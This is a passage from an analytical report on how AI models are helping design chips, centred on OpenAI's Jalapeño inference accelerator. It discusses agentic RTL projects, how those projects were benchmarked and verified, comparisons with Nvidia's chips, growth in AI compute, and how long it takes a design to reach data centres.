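OpenAI measured the instructions per cycle on programs the models had not seen and took the geometric mean so that no single program would dominate. A synthesis tool estimated the clock frequency. OpenAI then divided the speed by the best result it had observed for that core, so the best design scored 1. A design that failed a correctness check or took more than 16 times the original area scored zero.

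Suppose a core carries out 0.5 instructions per cycle at 400 MHz, or 200 million per second. A model raises the rate to 0.8 instructions per cycle, but the extra logic slows the clock to 300 MHz, so the new core carries out 240 million instructions per second. If the best known design manages 320 million, the new core scores 0.75 and the original scores 0.625. If the model produces this improvement in two runs out of three and a broken core that scores zero in the third, its average is 0.5, which is lower than the original core's score.

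With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol on both. Newer models were therefore better at the task. The averages don't show whether the newer models designed faster cores or just broke fewer of them, and a company that can discard the broken cores would care mostly about how fast the working ones are.

All five models scored higher when they started from written requirements than when they edited an existing core. OpenAI says this is partly because a new core could leave out features of the original, such as performance counters and some instructions, that did little for speed on the test programs. A company usually can't drop such features, because its customers' software may rely on them. Existing code may also have kept the models close to the original structure, though OpenAI didn't test this.

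The test score depends mostly on speed and hardly at all on size. A core twice as fast and ten times as big would score very well, but an accelerator designer would rather have ten of the originals. OpenAI acknowledges that the test would be more realistic with a tighter area limit, the missing features and timing checks after physical synthesis. Its results with AMD are better evidence about commercial design, because AMD had to preserve each block's behaviour and also cared about power and area.

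### Choosing an architecture in simulation

ArchAgent's cache policies beat the best earlier ones, but they are architectural ideas, not finished circuits. In *ArchAgent* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrites a C++ file in ChampSim, a program that simulates a processor's caches. ChampSim replays recorded memory accesses and counts how many instructions the processor completes per cycle.

The prompt described in *ArchAgent v2* (2026) tells the language model to act as an expert architect, describes the simulator and limits how much storage a policy may use, for example to 48 kilobytes. The limit rules out policies that would need too much memory on the chip, but someone would still have to write the RTL to find out whether a circuit could make a policy's decisions fast enough and at an acceptable power.

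*Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies language models to a larger architectural choice, the design of accelerators made of several small chips, called chiplets, in one package. The search must determine the number of chiplets, the multipliers and memory in each, and the speed of the connections. One simulation can take tens of minutes, so a method that needs thousands of attempts is impractical.

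Ordinary search methods use little more than the final score. In one example with 324 possible designs, such a method gave a chiplet 16,000 multipliers but only 2 megabytes of memory. The design scored very badly because it had too little memory, but the search then avoided large numbers of multipliers for a long time. It needed 86 simulations to find the best design. A language model using the full simulation report identified which calculation was slowing the chip down, and gave that chiplet both the 16,000 multipliers and 8 megabytes of memory. It found the best design in five simulations. If each simulation took half an hour, that would cut the search from 43 hours to two and a half.

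Li and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their idea. In their wider tests, a combined measure of delay, energy and cost was 25% to 94% lower for Beacon's designs than for those of other search methods. People still decided what could vary and what the simulator measured. Beacon couldn't have found a better accelerator that needed a kind of memory they hadn't included in the options.

### Higher-level languages

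Hardware code makes up less than 0.1% of public code, according to Youngman and colleagues, so language models have little of it to learn from. This shows in Verkor's work, where the agent sometimes read Verilog as ordinary software. It once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would give a shorter critical path, and corrected itself only after seeing the timing report.

OpenAI partly avoided this problem on Jalapeño by using XLS, a higher-level design language. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a language helps. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol do the same accelerator tasks both by writing RTL directly and by writing C++ that a high-level synthesis tool turned into RTL. The models had up to five one-hour rounds, and a hidden test checked the results.

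The C++ designs were on average 2.31 times as fast as those written directly in RTL, and 2.62 times as fast after the models edited the RTL that the synthesis tool produced. Gemini failed to produce a valid design on three of nine tasks when it wrote RTL directly, but on none when it wrote C++. On six tasks where both models succeeded in both languages, the weaker model's designs reached 40% of the stronger one's speed-up in RTL and 95% in C++, because the synthesis tool made up for most of what the weaker model didn't know.

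One task was to remove duplicate boxes drawn around the same object in a picture. In C++, a model needed one short instruction to split the data into 256 parts and another to process them in parallel. A tool then converted the C++ into nearly 44,000 lines of Verilog, including the wiring. When the same model wrote the Verilog itself, its circuit processed at most 32 boxes at once. That circuit needed about 15 times as many clock cycles but used about a twentieth of the logic, so much of the C++ version's speed came from using more of the chip.

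The models could still improve a circuit after the tool had generated it. One circuit had to find the larger of q × min and q × max, and the tool built two multipliers and compared the results. Gemini found that the sign of q determines which product is larger, so the circuit could choose min or max first and multiply once. This halved the number of multipliers with almost no change in the cycle count.

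Direct RTL did better on two small tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol's circuits were nearly twice as fast as its C++ versions. Ding and colleagues used an FPGA and ran each experiment once, so a repeat could change individual results. But the overall pattern is large enough that a few lucky runs probably don't explain it.

Another remedy is to give models more practice with hardware. OpenAI and Synopsys plan to train a model called GPT-Synopsys to use Synopsys's EDA tools as expert designers do. If it works, engineers could let the model run a long series of tools and decide what to try when one reports a problem. OpenAI has announced no results. Youngman and colleagues caution that although models trained with rewards from design tools have done well on isolated tasks, this success hasn't carried over well to decisions that affect several stages of the design.

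### What people still do

The projects with the most autonomous AI have so far had the weakest tests.

| Project | Most that the AI did | What people supplied | Strongest reported test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño's circuits | Improved circuits under supervision | The architecture and the original circuits | Manufactured chips |
| VerCore | Ran the tools from RTL to layout | 219 words, including the pipeline's five stages | Simulation against Spike |
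| Redwood | Produced everything below the specification | An architectural specification | Language models running on an FPGA |
| VerTQ | Chose the architecture and ran the tools | A page of instructions, TurboQuant and its software | Simulation and an FPGA layout |
| ArchAgent | Invented a cache policy | The simulator and a storage limit | Simulation of recorded workloads |

People wrote a specification or set a goal in every case, and small omissions affected the result. VerCore's description limits the average number of cycles per instruction, so Verkor's agent added a cycle counter to its tests and checked the limit itself. When the limit was left out, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches. An engineer who didn't know that branches were a common weakness might not have thought to include the limit.

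An agent can need far more explanation to change an existing design than to create a new one. When Verkor asked its agent to add a feature to an open-source network switch, the instructions specified packet formats, buffers and which traffic should go first. Krishna and his co-authors say this was considerably more detail than they usually give for a new design. Commercial teams usually start with an existing chip, so new designs such as VerCore and VerTQ may make the job look easier than it normally is.

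After VerCore, Krishna's team considered experienced architects essential. They now say that the newer agent can make its own architectural trade-offs, and VerTQ supports that claim. But the agent still sometimes aimed for an unrealistic clock speed, or proposed complicated changes to the RTL when a small change to a tool's settings would have fixed the problem. People also chose what to build, so the agent didn't have to predict whether customers would want TurboQuant in hardware by the time a chip was ready.

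Verification is harder to hand over to AI agents than the speed of these projects suggests. Architect Labs says that tests covered at least 95% of every Redwood block, and that no bugs appeared when the design first moved to the FPGA. Code coverage measures how much of the RTL the tests have exercised, while functional coverage measures how many situations from a prepared list they have tried. Neither measures the share of bugs found. If the list leaves out a situation, the tests can reach 100% functional coverage without trying it.

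The same AI system wrote Redwood's circuits and its tests. If it misunderstood the specification, it could have made the same mistake in both, and the tests would not have caught it. VerCore was better protected against this because people had written Spike independently. Redwood's runs with real language models also provide an outside check, but only of the situations those models happen to create.

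The choice of test inputs also matters. Verkor's agent tested a 32-bit floating-point adder on 918,000 of about 1.8 × 10^19 possible input pairs. A good engineer picks the cases most likely to fail, such as numbers that almost cancel out.

Benchmarks suggest that language models have been weakest here. Youngman and colleagues report that leading systems pass more than 95% of problems in two common tests of writing small RTL modules. On a harder benchmark that includes writing testbenches, stating properties that a circuit must always satisfy, and designing in several steps, pass rates ranged from about 3% to 34%. Those results may come from older models than the ones Verkor and OpenAI used, so the gap between the tasks is more informative than the rates.

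One system reportedly failed completely on designs longer than about 3,500 lines. Verkor says its agent has fixed bugs and timing problems in a much more complex processor and can handle millions of lines of Verilog without particular difficulty. Verkor has not published a success rate for that work.

At least one project has gone as far as tape-out. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a small, formally verified design that one person and a group of AI agents took from an empty folder to a community manufacturing run in five weeks of evenings and weekends. Many designers share the cost of the masks on such a run, so each loses little if a design has a mistake. Before a leading-edge chip is manufactured, somebody has to decide that the design is ready, and a mistake costs far more.

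That person needs to know why the AI made its choices. Youngman and colleagues found that design systems have become autonomous faster than they have become explainable, and regard this as a major obstacle to adoption. Verkor has already run into a related problem. Its agent can finish a large task in days, but people then have to review the result, and Krishna and colleagues call this review the major bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through, before the agent starts, what power, performance and area they need.

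## How much a better chip design adds to AI's computing power

OpenAI's models helped make the Jalapeño chip's matrix unit 10% smaller. That doesn't make the chip 10% more powerful, because the unit fills only part of the silicon and is sometimes idle until data arrives. So far, people's choices about number formats, instructions and memory have added far more computing power than AI-designed circuits have. Buying more chips has also added far more than those circuits.

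### From the block to the chip

If matrix units fill a share s of the die (the chip's piece of silicon), making them 10% smaller frees s × 10% of the die. OpenAI hasn't published the share for Jalapeño, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Share of the die in matrix units | Die area freed | Extra chips from the same silicon | Extra matrix units if the die stays the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
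| 20% | 2% | 2.0% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.3% | 11% |

A designer can shrink the die and get a few per cent more chips from each wafer, or keep the die the same size and use the freed space for more matrix units. Ten new units fit where nine old ones did, so the second option raises peak arithmetic by 11%, whatever share of the die the units occupy. But the extra units also need data and power, and if the designer has to enlarge everything else in proportion, the gain drops back to 2% or 5%.

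OpenAI used the space for more arithmetic. Jalapeño's compute die is already about as large as a chip-printing machine can make, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI says in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the improved circuits let its team fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule.

### When memory sets the speed

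Faster arithmetic speeds up a job only when arithmetic is the slowest part of it. ServeTheHome reports that Jalapeño can perform 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and read 15.4 trillion bytes a second from memory. That works out to 870 operations for each byte read.

To generate a token, the chip reads the model's parameters and uses each one in a multiplication and an addition. A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte, so the chip does only four operations per byte it reads. It can do more per byte by using the same parameters to answer several requests at once. The matrix units are fully busy only when the chip handles about 218 requests together (870 ÷ 4). With 20 requests they are busy 9% of the time, so adding 11% more units would not speed up the chip. The real threshold is higher than 218, because the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each conversation.

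Adding matrix units does speed up prompt processing. The chip processes thousands of prompt tokens together with the same parameters, so its speed is limited by arithmetic, and 11% more matrix units cut the time to 90% of what it was. Suppose a chip spends 30% of its time on prompts and 70% on generating answers. With the extra units, the same work takes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.97 of the time, a gain of about 3%.

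Faster memory doesn't remove every delay. ServeTheHome reports that the combined memory bandwidth of 128 Jalapeño chips would allow 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for each user. OpenAI acknowledges that the real system falls well below that, because the processors also wait for data to move between parts of the system.

Moving data takes energy as well as time. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2023), lists 0.2 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication and 640 picojoules for reading 32 bits from memory outside the chip. Those 32 bits hold four 8-bit numbers, so fetching a number uses 800 times as much energy as multiplying it. The same read from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes 5 picojoules. These figures are for an old manufacturing process, but they show why keeping data close to the arithmetic circuits can save more energy than improving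 the multiplier.

### Where earlier gains came from

Dally has also estimated what made Nvidia's GPUs faster. In 2023 he counted a 1,000-fold gain over ten years, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the estimate to 5,000-fold over twelve years. The factors multiply, so the table also gives them as doublings, which can be added.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2024 | Factor | Doublings |
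|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| Two dies in one GPU | 2 | 1.0 |

Number formats come first because a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits. Dally counts a 32-fold gain from halving the number of bits three times, though a fourfold gain from each halving would give 64. The lower figure fits Nvidia's specifications, which show the B200 GPU doing only twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones.

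He explains the second factor in a talk at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its data. A single multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so overhead accounts for 95% of the energy. Nvidia's first matrix instruction used 110 picojoules to do 128 operations, which cut the overhead to 21%.

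Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. It doubles the speed only if developers first remove half of a model's parameters in a pattern the chip can use. The last factor comes from counting two dies as one GPU, so it isn't an efficiency gain. Dally admits that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting this way.

AI is not reported to have contributed to any of these five gains. The AI-designed adders in Nvidia's Hopper GPU and the AI-made layouts in Google's TPUs make existing formats and instructions slightly more efficient. An 11% increase in arithmetic is 0.15 of a doubling, while Dally's factors add up to more than 12 doublings. His total exaggerates the gain in real work, though, because it compares each chip's peak speed in its smallest format and leaves out time spent waiting for memory.

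Some of these sources are nearly used up. Dally puts instruction overhead in current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would add only about 12% to their efficiency. Number formats can't be halved many more times after 4 bits. He still expects another tenfold gain from sparsity, number formats and data movement together, and a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised models. AI systems could help find these gains. A 2-bit format that kept models accurate, for instance, would improve efficiency far more than any multiplier redesign published so far.

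### Jalapeño against Nvidia's chips

Jalapeño is the best available test of what an accelerator designed with AI's help can do, because OpenAI has published results for the whole chip. OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind Shan and colleagues' report. The table shows the highest throughput each system reached, counting prompt and answer tokens together. OpenAI published the first three columns of figures, and the last is calculated from the power ratings.

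| Model | Jalapeño (tokens/s per kW) | Nvidia (tokens/s per kW) | Jalapeño's lead per watt | Jalapeño's speed per chip, relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 (GB200) | 1.9× | 1.1× |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 (GB300) | 1.7× | 0.8× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 (GB300) | 1.5× | 0.8× |

OpenAI calculated tokens per kilowatt by dividing each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. On DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, one Jalapeño has lower throughput than one Nvidia chip, but its rated power is only about half as high.

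Jalapeño drew at most 550 watts in these tests, so dividing by its measured power instead of its rated power would raise its score by at least 27%. The Nvidia chips may also have drawn less than their ratings, but OpenAI doesn't give their measured power. Chip ratings also leave out the host computers and network switches. Shan and colleagues put the power of a 128-chip Jalapeño system at roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. Jalapeño still led when they compared systems by all the electricity a data centre draws.

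OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño delivers 54 to 104 times the throughput of the Nvidia system when both answer each user at the Nvidia system's top speed. The ratio is so large because the Nvidia system can serve almost no users at once at that speed. It matters for customers who will pay for very fast answers, but it is a poor guide to the total work a data centre could do.

Nvidia's systems do better with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 narrows from 1.7 to 1.5 times when only the GB300 uses this feature, according to ServeTheHome. Jalapeño should also get faster once OpenAI adds it.

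Shan and colleagues are impressed, but they list serious caveats. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and Shan's team watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's lab but did not run the full suite themselves. Each test used a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, which is easier than the long, many-step sessions of an AI agent. They also call the comparison with Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300) "somewhat incomplete and unfair", because Jalapeño has a newer kind of memory that Nvidia introduces in its next generation, Rubin. Against the early Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July 2026, Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt, but about the same number per dollar.

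### How much of the lead came from AI

The specifications alone could explain most of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell. Jalapeño has 15.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, compared with 8 for the GB300. Figures from Tom's Hardware imply that it has 3.9 times as much bandwidth and 1.8 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per rated watt. The foundry TSMC makes Jalapeño on a 3-nanometre process, while Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre one.

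Comparing Jalapeño with Rubin removes most of the advantage that came from its newer process and memory. Shan and colleagues put each Rubin die at 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, drawing 900 to 1,150 watts. Jalapeño does about as much arithmetic per watt as a Rubin die drawing 900 watts, and 26% more than one drawing 1,150 watts. Its lead over Rubin in tokens per megawatt therefore probably comes more from how it moves data to its arithmetic units than from the efficiency of the arithmetic itself.

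OpenAI's architects divided its chip into 64 slices, each with its own nearby portion of memory, so most data travels a short distance. A separate network handles the messages that the slices exchange most often. The architects also used smaller matrix arrays than Google's TPUs do, which leaves fewer multipliers idle when a model's matrices don't fit the array neatly. OpenAI credits the gains to designing the chip, memory, network and software together.

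The AI-designed circuits can account for only a small part of the lead. Even if the matrix and vector units filled the entire die, their area savings of 10% and 8% would make room for at most 11% more arithmetic. Without that gain, a lead of 1.5 times would still be 1.35 times, and a lead of 1.9 times would still be 1.7 times.

This limit covers only the space saved. Any power savings would add to it, but OpenAI hasn't said how large they are. The benchmark results also depend on kernels that AI helped write, and without AI the chip might have arrived later. For comparison, a revised version of Jalapeño already in production at the foundry should do about 25% more work per watt than the version tested.

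### How an inference chip can help develop models

Jalapeño isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia for that, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. Its 4-bit arithmetic may be too imprecise for the small adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters. The chip could still contribute to the hardware loop by helping to make the next model, because developers increasingly use inference for that, too.

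Reinforcement learning, for example, needs many attempts at each problem, and a language model produces them by inference. Suppose inference takes 70% of the energy in a training run, and Jalapeño does it 1.5 times as efficiently. The run then needs 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 1.5 = 0.77 times as much energy, so the same electricity supports 30% more training. The 70% is only an example, and the gain would be small for a model trained mostly on existing text.

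Faster inference also shortens the work of research agents, which are models that write code, run experiments and read the results for a developer's staff. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from a research group that tracks AI's growth, reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. On DeepSeek R1, the shortest time to complete a request was 1.65 seconds on Jalapeño and 5.99 on the GB300. An agent that makes 200 such requests one after another would wait 5.5 minutes instead of 20. The saving would be a smaller share of the total time if the agent also spent hours waiting for experiments to finish.

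OpenAI could also move customers' requests to Jalapeño and use the freed GPUs for research. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports suggest that most of the company's computing power in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs. Much of the rest was presumably for experiments, so research could absorb many of the freed GPUs. But OpenAI also says it wants to serve growing demand, and cheaper answers may attract enough customers to use up the freed computing power.

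### Better chips and more chips

AI's computing power has grown much faster than chips have improved, because companies keep buying more of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power use and hardware cost doubled each year. Performance per watt therefore rose by only about 25% a year. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports that the number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year, so performance per chip grew by a similar factor. But a large part of that gain came from chips that use more electricity.

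Epoch AI's newer figures can be split the same way for all AI chips and for OpenAI. The last column shows growth in computing power divided by growth in power use, except for price-performance, which Epoch AI estimates directly.

| Growth per year | Computing power | More resources | Better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading machines, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 2× the power | 1.25× per watt |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | about 1.7× the spending | 1.49× per dollar |
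| OpenAI's chips, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1× | 3.1× the power | 1.3× per watt |

OpenAI's row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. In two years, the company's power use grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, and its computing capacity grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs to 1.7 million. Measured in doublings, about four fifths of the growth in computing capacity came from using more power.

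The last column is also an upper limit on what chip design contributed, because it includes gains from finer manufacturing processes and better memory. Performance per dollar depends on chipmakers' prices as well. It barely rose until mid-2024, then about doubled as Blackwell became the majority of new spending.

A one-off design gain is small compared with growth at this rate. If AI made every new accelerator 5% more powerful at no extra cost, the gain would equal about 19 days of growth in the computing power of chips sold. AI would have to deliver gains of about 70% every year to contribute as much to growth as the extra spending does.

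Totals that count only arithmetic can miss other improvements, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Better memory and networks can therefore add a great deal of useful capacity that the usual totals leave out.

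### Electricity, factories and memory

Companies can't keep increasing their spending at the same rate if what they buy runs short. The big cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, and demand for tokens still appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts a shortage soon if these trends continue, particularly for agents that work with long texts. Better chips would then matter more, because companies couldn't simply buy more of the old ones.

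Which chip improvements help depends on what is scarce. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI has the money and floor space for more chips but not the electricity. Companies can install chips faster than power companies can connect new sites to the grid, so some build their own gas turbines. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. In an existing site of that size, chips that do 1.5 times as much work per watt would add as much capacity as another half-gigawatt site. A smaller multiplier circuit that uses the same power would add no capacity.

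The smaller multiplier helps if factory capacity is the bottleneck, because each wafer yields more chips or more powerful ones. But each Jalapeño chip needs 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory regardless of the size of its multipliers, so shrinking them doesn't help if memory is scarce. In that case, a design that serves more users from the same memory would be more valuable.

A better chip design also has to be produced in volume to add much computing power. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, and they expect the main difficulties to be producing the hardware and running it reliably. A hundred megawatts is about 5% of the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If those systems do 1.7 times as much inference per watt as the chips they replace, the whole fleet's computing power rises by less than 4%.

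## How long it takes from a better design to chips in use

OpenAI says it went from initial design to tape-out of its Jalapeño chip in nine months, and believes nobody has developed an advanced high-performance chip faster. Getting the chip into data centres takes much longer. OpenAI began work on it in mid-2024, and most of the first generation is due to leave the factory in late 2027, almost three and a half years later.

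### What the nine months cover

When OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño in June, a summary line said the chip went "from design to production" in nine months, while the main text said it went from initial design to tape-out in that time. The main text must be right, because OpenAI had only engineering samples in June. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), the nine months started with the first RTL code, and the project took just under 20 months to get from a first architecture to a first chip. OpenAI's architects had therefore worked on the chip for months before what OpenAI called the "initial design".

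Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team. Nine months before that tape-out is February 2025, so the calendar looks roughly like this:

| Date | Event | Months since work began |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and design work begin | 0 |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | 7 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 |
| May 2026 | First chips arrive from the foundry | 22 |
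| August 2026 | First benchmark results; the foundry is making a revised version | 25 |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | 29 |
| End of 2027 | Most of the planned output | 41 |

Most of the other published dates fit. If the first architecture came less than 20 months before the first chips, it dates from the autumn of 2024, a few months after hiring began. OpenAI says its engineers started using o3-mini on the chip in early 2025, about when they began writing RTL.

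Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *This is how AI should be used* that the models improved enormously between the start of "that work, back in November 2025" and the tape-out. That date doesn't fit, because the work ended that month. He may have meant November 2024 or been thinking of the revised version of the chip.

### Whether deployment has begun

In August 2026 OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño for production and planned to start installing it in its data centres by the end of the year. Later reports disagree about its progress. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* describes the chip as "being deployed internally". In November, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* still gave late 2026 as the expected date for small first deployments. *Broadcom-Aktie*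 (2026), a German article for investors, cites unattributed market reports from early December that the chips are already shipping.

Some Jalapeño systems are probably running in data centres for testing. Shan and colleagues reported in August that OpenAI would gather reliability data with data-centre partners until January. None of these reports shows that the chip was processing customers' requests by early December.

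Producing the chips in large numbers will take longer. Broadcom's chief executive described 2026 as a year of small prototype runs, with meaningful scale in 2027 and full production in early 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Builds Its Own AI Chip in Latest Challenge to Nvidia*. The chips also need data centre space. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relays a report from The Information, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI is negotiating to put about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy. At 160 kilowatts per 128-chip system, 300 megawatts would power up to 240,000 chips. But SB Energy was still in talks to borrow the billions of dollars it needs to build out the site.

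### From tape-out to the data centre

The first chips arrived six months after tape-out. In those months the foundry had to make the masks, print the wafers and package each compute die with its memory. This work takes just as long however quickly engineers finish the design.

OpenAI then allowed about seven months between the first chips and the first deployment. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* warns that "a nine-month tape-out is not the same as a nine-month product" and says engineers still have to confirm that the silicon works, raise the yield (the share of chips on each wafer that are good enough to use), build the chips into complete systems and finish the software. Some of this time is spent waiting, because testing whether chips survive months of heavy use takes months, however quickly an AI system can analyze the results.

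Nvidia has brought many data-centre chips to market. Shan and colleagues say its Rubin taped out in October 2025 and was starting to ship to customers in late August 2026, about ten months later. If OpenAI keeps to its plan, Jalapeño will have taken about 13 months from tape-out to first deployment. Rubin is only one case, but it suggests that even an experienced company needs most of a year to get from tape-out to shipping.

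AI can shorten some of this time. Infobae reports that OpenAI used its models to write software for testing the first chips, and believes that finding performance problems sooner will bring volume production forward. Getting the design right before tape-out could save more time. An AI system that prevented a respin might save as much time as one that wrote the RTL twice as fast.

### How much of the speed came from AI

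Ho told Tom's Hardware that companies used to need roughly 18 months to two years, often with an existing design to build on. OpenAI saved 9 to 15 months compared with that baseline. He credits "a very talented team with the help of AI" but doesn't say how much each contributed.

Greg Brockman gave a smaller figure while the project was under way, saying the models' optimisations took weeks off the schedule, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, a summary of a Business Insider report. Even ten weeks would be only about a quarter of the time saved at the lower end of Ho's range. But Brockman was talking about the search for smaller circuits, and the models also helped engineers write and check code, so AI's full contribution was probably larger.

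Broadcom also made the project faster by bringing long experience and doing most of the physical design. Ho says that OpenAI started with nothing and had "not a line of code" to refer to, but this presumably describes only OpenAI's own work. OpenAI hasn't said how much of Jalapeño's logic came from Broadcom or other suppliers. It's also unclear whether the team's average size of fewer than 100 people includes Broadcom's engineers. That is very few people for such a chip, but much less remarkable if the count leaves those engineers out.

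OpenAI also avoided technologies that could have delayed the chip. Ho says the architects made "pragmatic trade-offs", doing without 3D stacking, which puts one die on top of another, and co-packaged optics, which puts optical links in the chip's package. They chose an AMD processor for the host computers because Ho considered Nvidia's newer Vera less mature. They did take a risk on memory, since Jalapeño is among the first chips to use HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. Still, avoiding most of the difficult options should shorten a project whether or not the team uses AI.

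Starting from scratch may have helped, too. Shan and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't have to keep the chip compatible with older software.

Outside observers are impressed by OpenAI's schedule, but not all of them credit AI. Shan and colleagues say it shows that claims of AI speeding up chip design are real. They also say the result didn't surprise them, because OpenAI spent a lot of money, made pragmatic decisions and had an excellent team. Peddie, in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, calls the 16 months to tape-out unusually fast for a company's first chip. None of them had a comparable project done without AI to measure against.

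The revised chip, B0, complicates the comparison further, because the team may have reached tape-out in nine months partly by leaving improvements for later. Tom's Hardware says B0's gain of up to 25% in work per watt is closer to that of a new generation than of an ordinary revision. It suspects that the first design contained oversights, but can't tell whether people or AI made them.

If B0 is the version that OpenAI installs in large numbers, the time to B0 matters more. The foundry was already making it in August 2026, at most 18 months after the first RTL. Eighteen months is the lower end of Ho's old baseline, but the baseline would be longer if it included revisions, since even experienced chipmakers often need a few attempts, according to eWeek. OpenAI therefore probably saved time, but less than a comparison of nine months with two years suggests.

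OpenAI's next chips should provide better evidence. The company will have experience from Jalapeño and much stronger models, but it may also try harder technologies. Ho declined to promise another nine-month design and expects only that the work will "go faster than if you didn't have AI models".

### What happens when the design stage shrinks

Suppose a chip takes 36 months from specification to volume use. Design takes the first 18 months, and fabrication, testing and increasing production take the other 18. If AI speeds up only design, the later stages still take 18 months. The last column assumes that a developer releases a better AI model every four months.

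| Design stage | Remaining stages | Whole cycle | Share of the original cycle | AI models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | 100% | 9 |
| 9 months | 18 months | 27 months | 75% | about 7 |
| 2 weeks | 18 months | 18.5 months | 51% | about 5 |

If design takes 18 months of a 36-month cycle, halving the design time shortens the cycle by a quarter. Cutting it to two weeks makes design about 36 times as fast but the whole cycle less than twice as fast, because the other stages still take 18 months. If the two-week design then needed a revision that added six months, the cycle would grow from 18.5 to 24.5 months, losing about a third of the time saved.

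Jalapeño's schedule has an even longer stretch after tape-out, 25 of its 41 months. If OpenAI had written and laid out the RTL in two weeks instead of nine months, the project would still take 32.5 months, or 79% as long. If it had compressed everything before tape-out into two weeks, including hiring and architecture, the project would still take 25.5 months. Achieving Ricursive's goal of designing chips in weeks would therefore shorten the schedule a great deal, but large numbers of chips would still arrive years after the first idea.

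The assumption of a new model every four months is close to OpenAI's recent pace. Between o3-mini in early 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI used at least o3, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in its work on the Jalapeño chip or ran them on it. That makes five steps from one model to the next in about 21 months, though some of them were small. Over the same period, OpenAI took one chip from its first RTL nearly to deployment.

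Because of this difference in pace, the AI models that help design a chip are always old by the time the chip is in use. The models available in November 2025 helped design the first version of Jalapeño, and most of the chips will arrive two years later. If a newer model finds a better multiplier design in the meantime, OpenAI can use that design only in a revision or in the next generation.

A shorter design stage still lets architects choose number formats and memory later, which is the benefit Ricursive's founders point to. In the example, they would decide 18.5 months before volume use instead of up to 36.

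### When a better chip is worth installing

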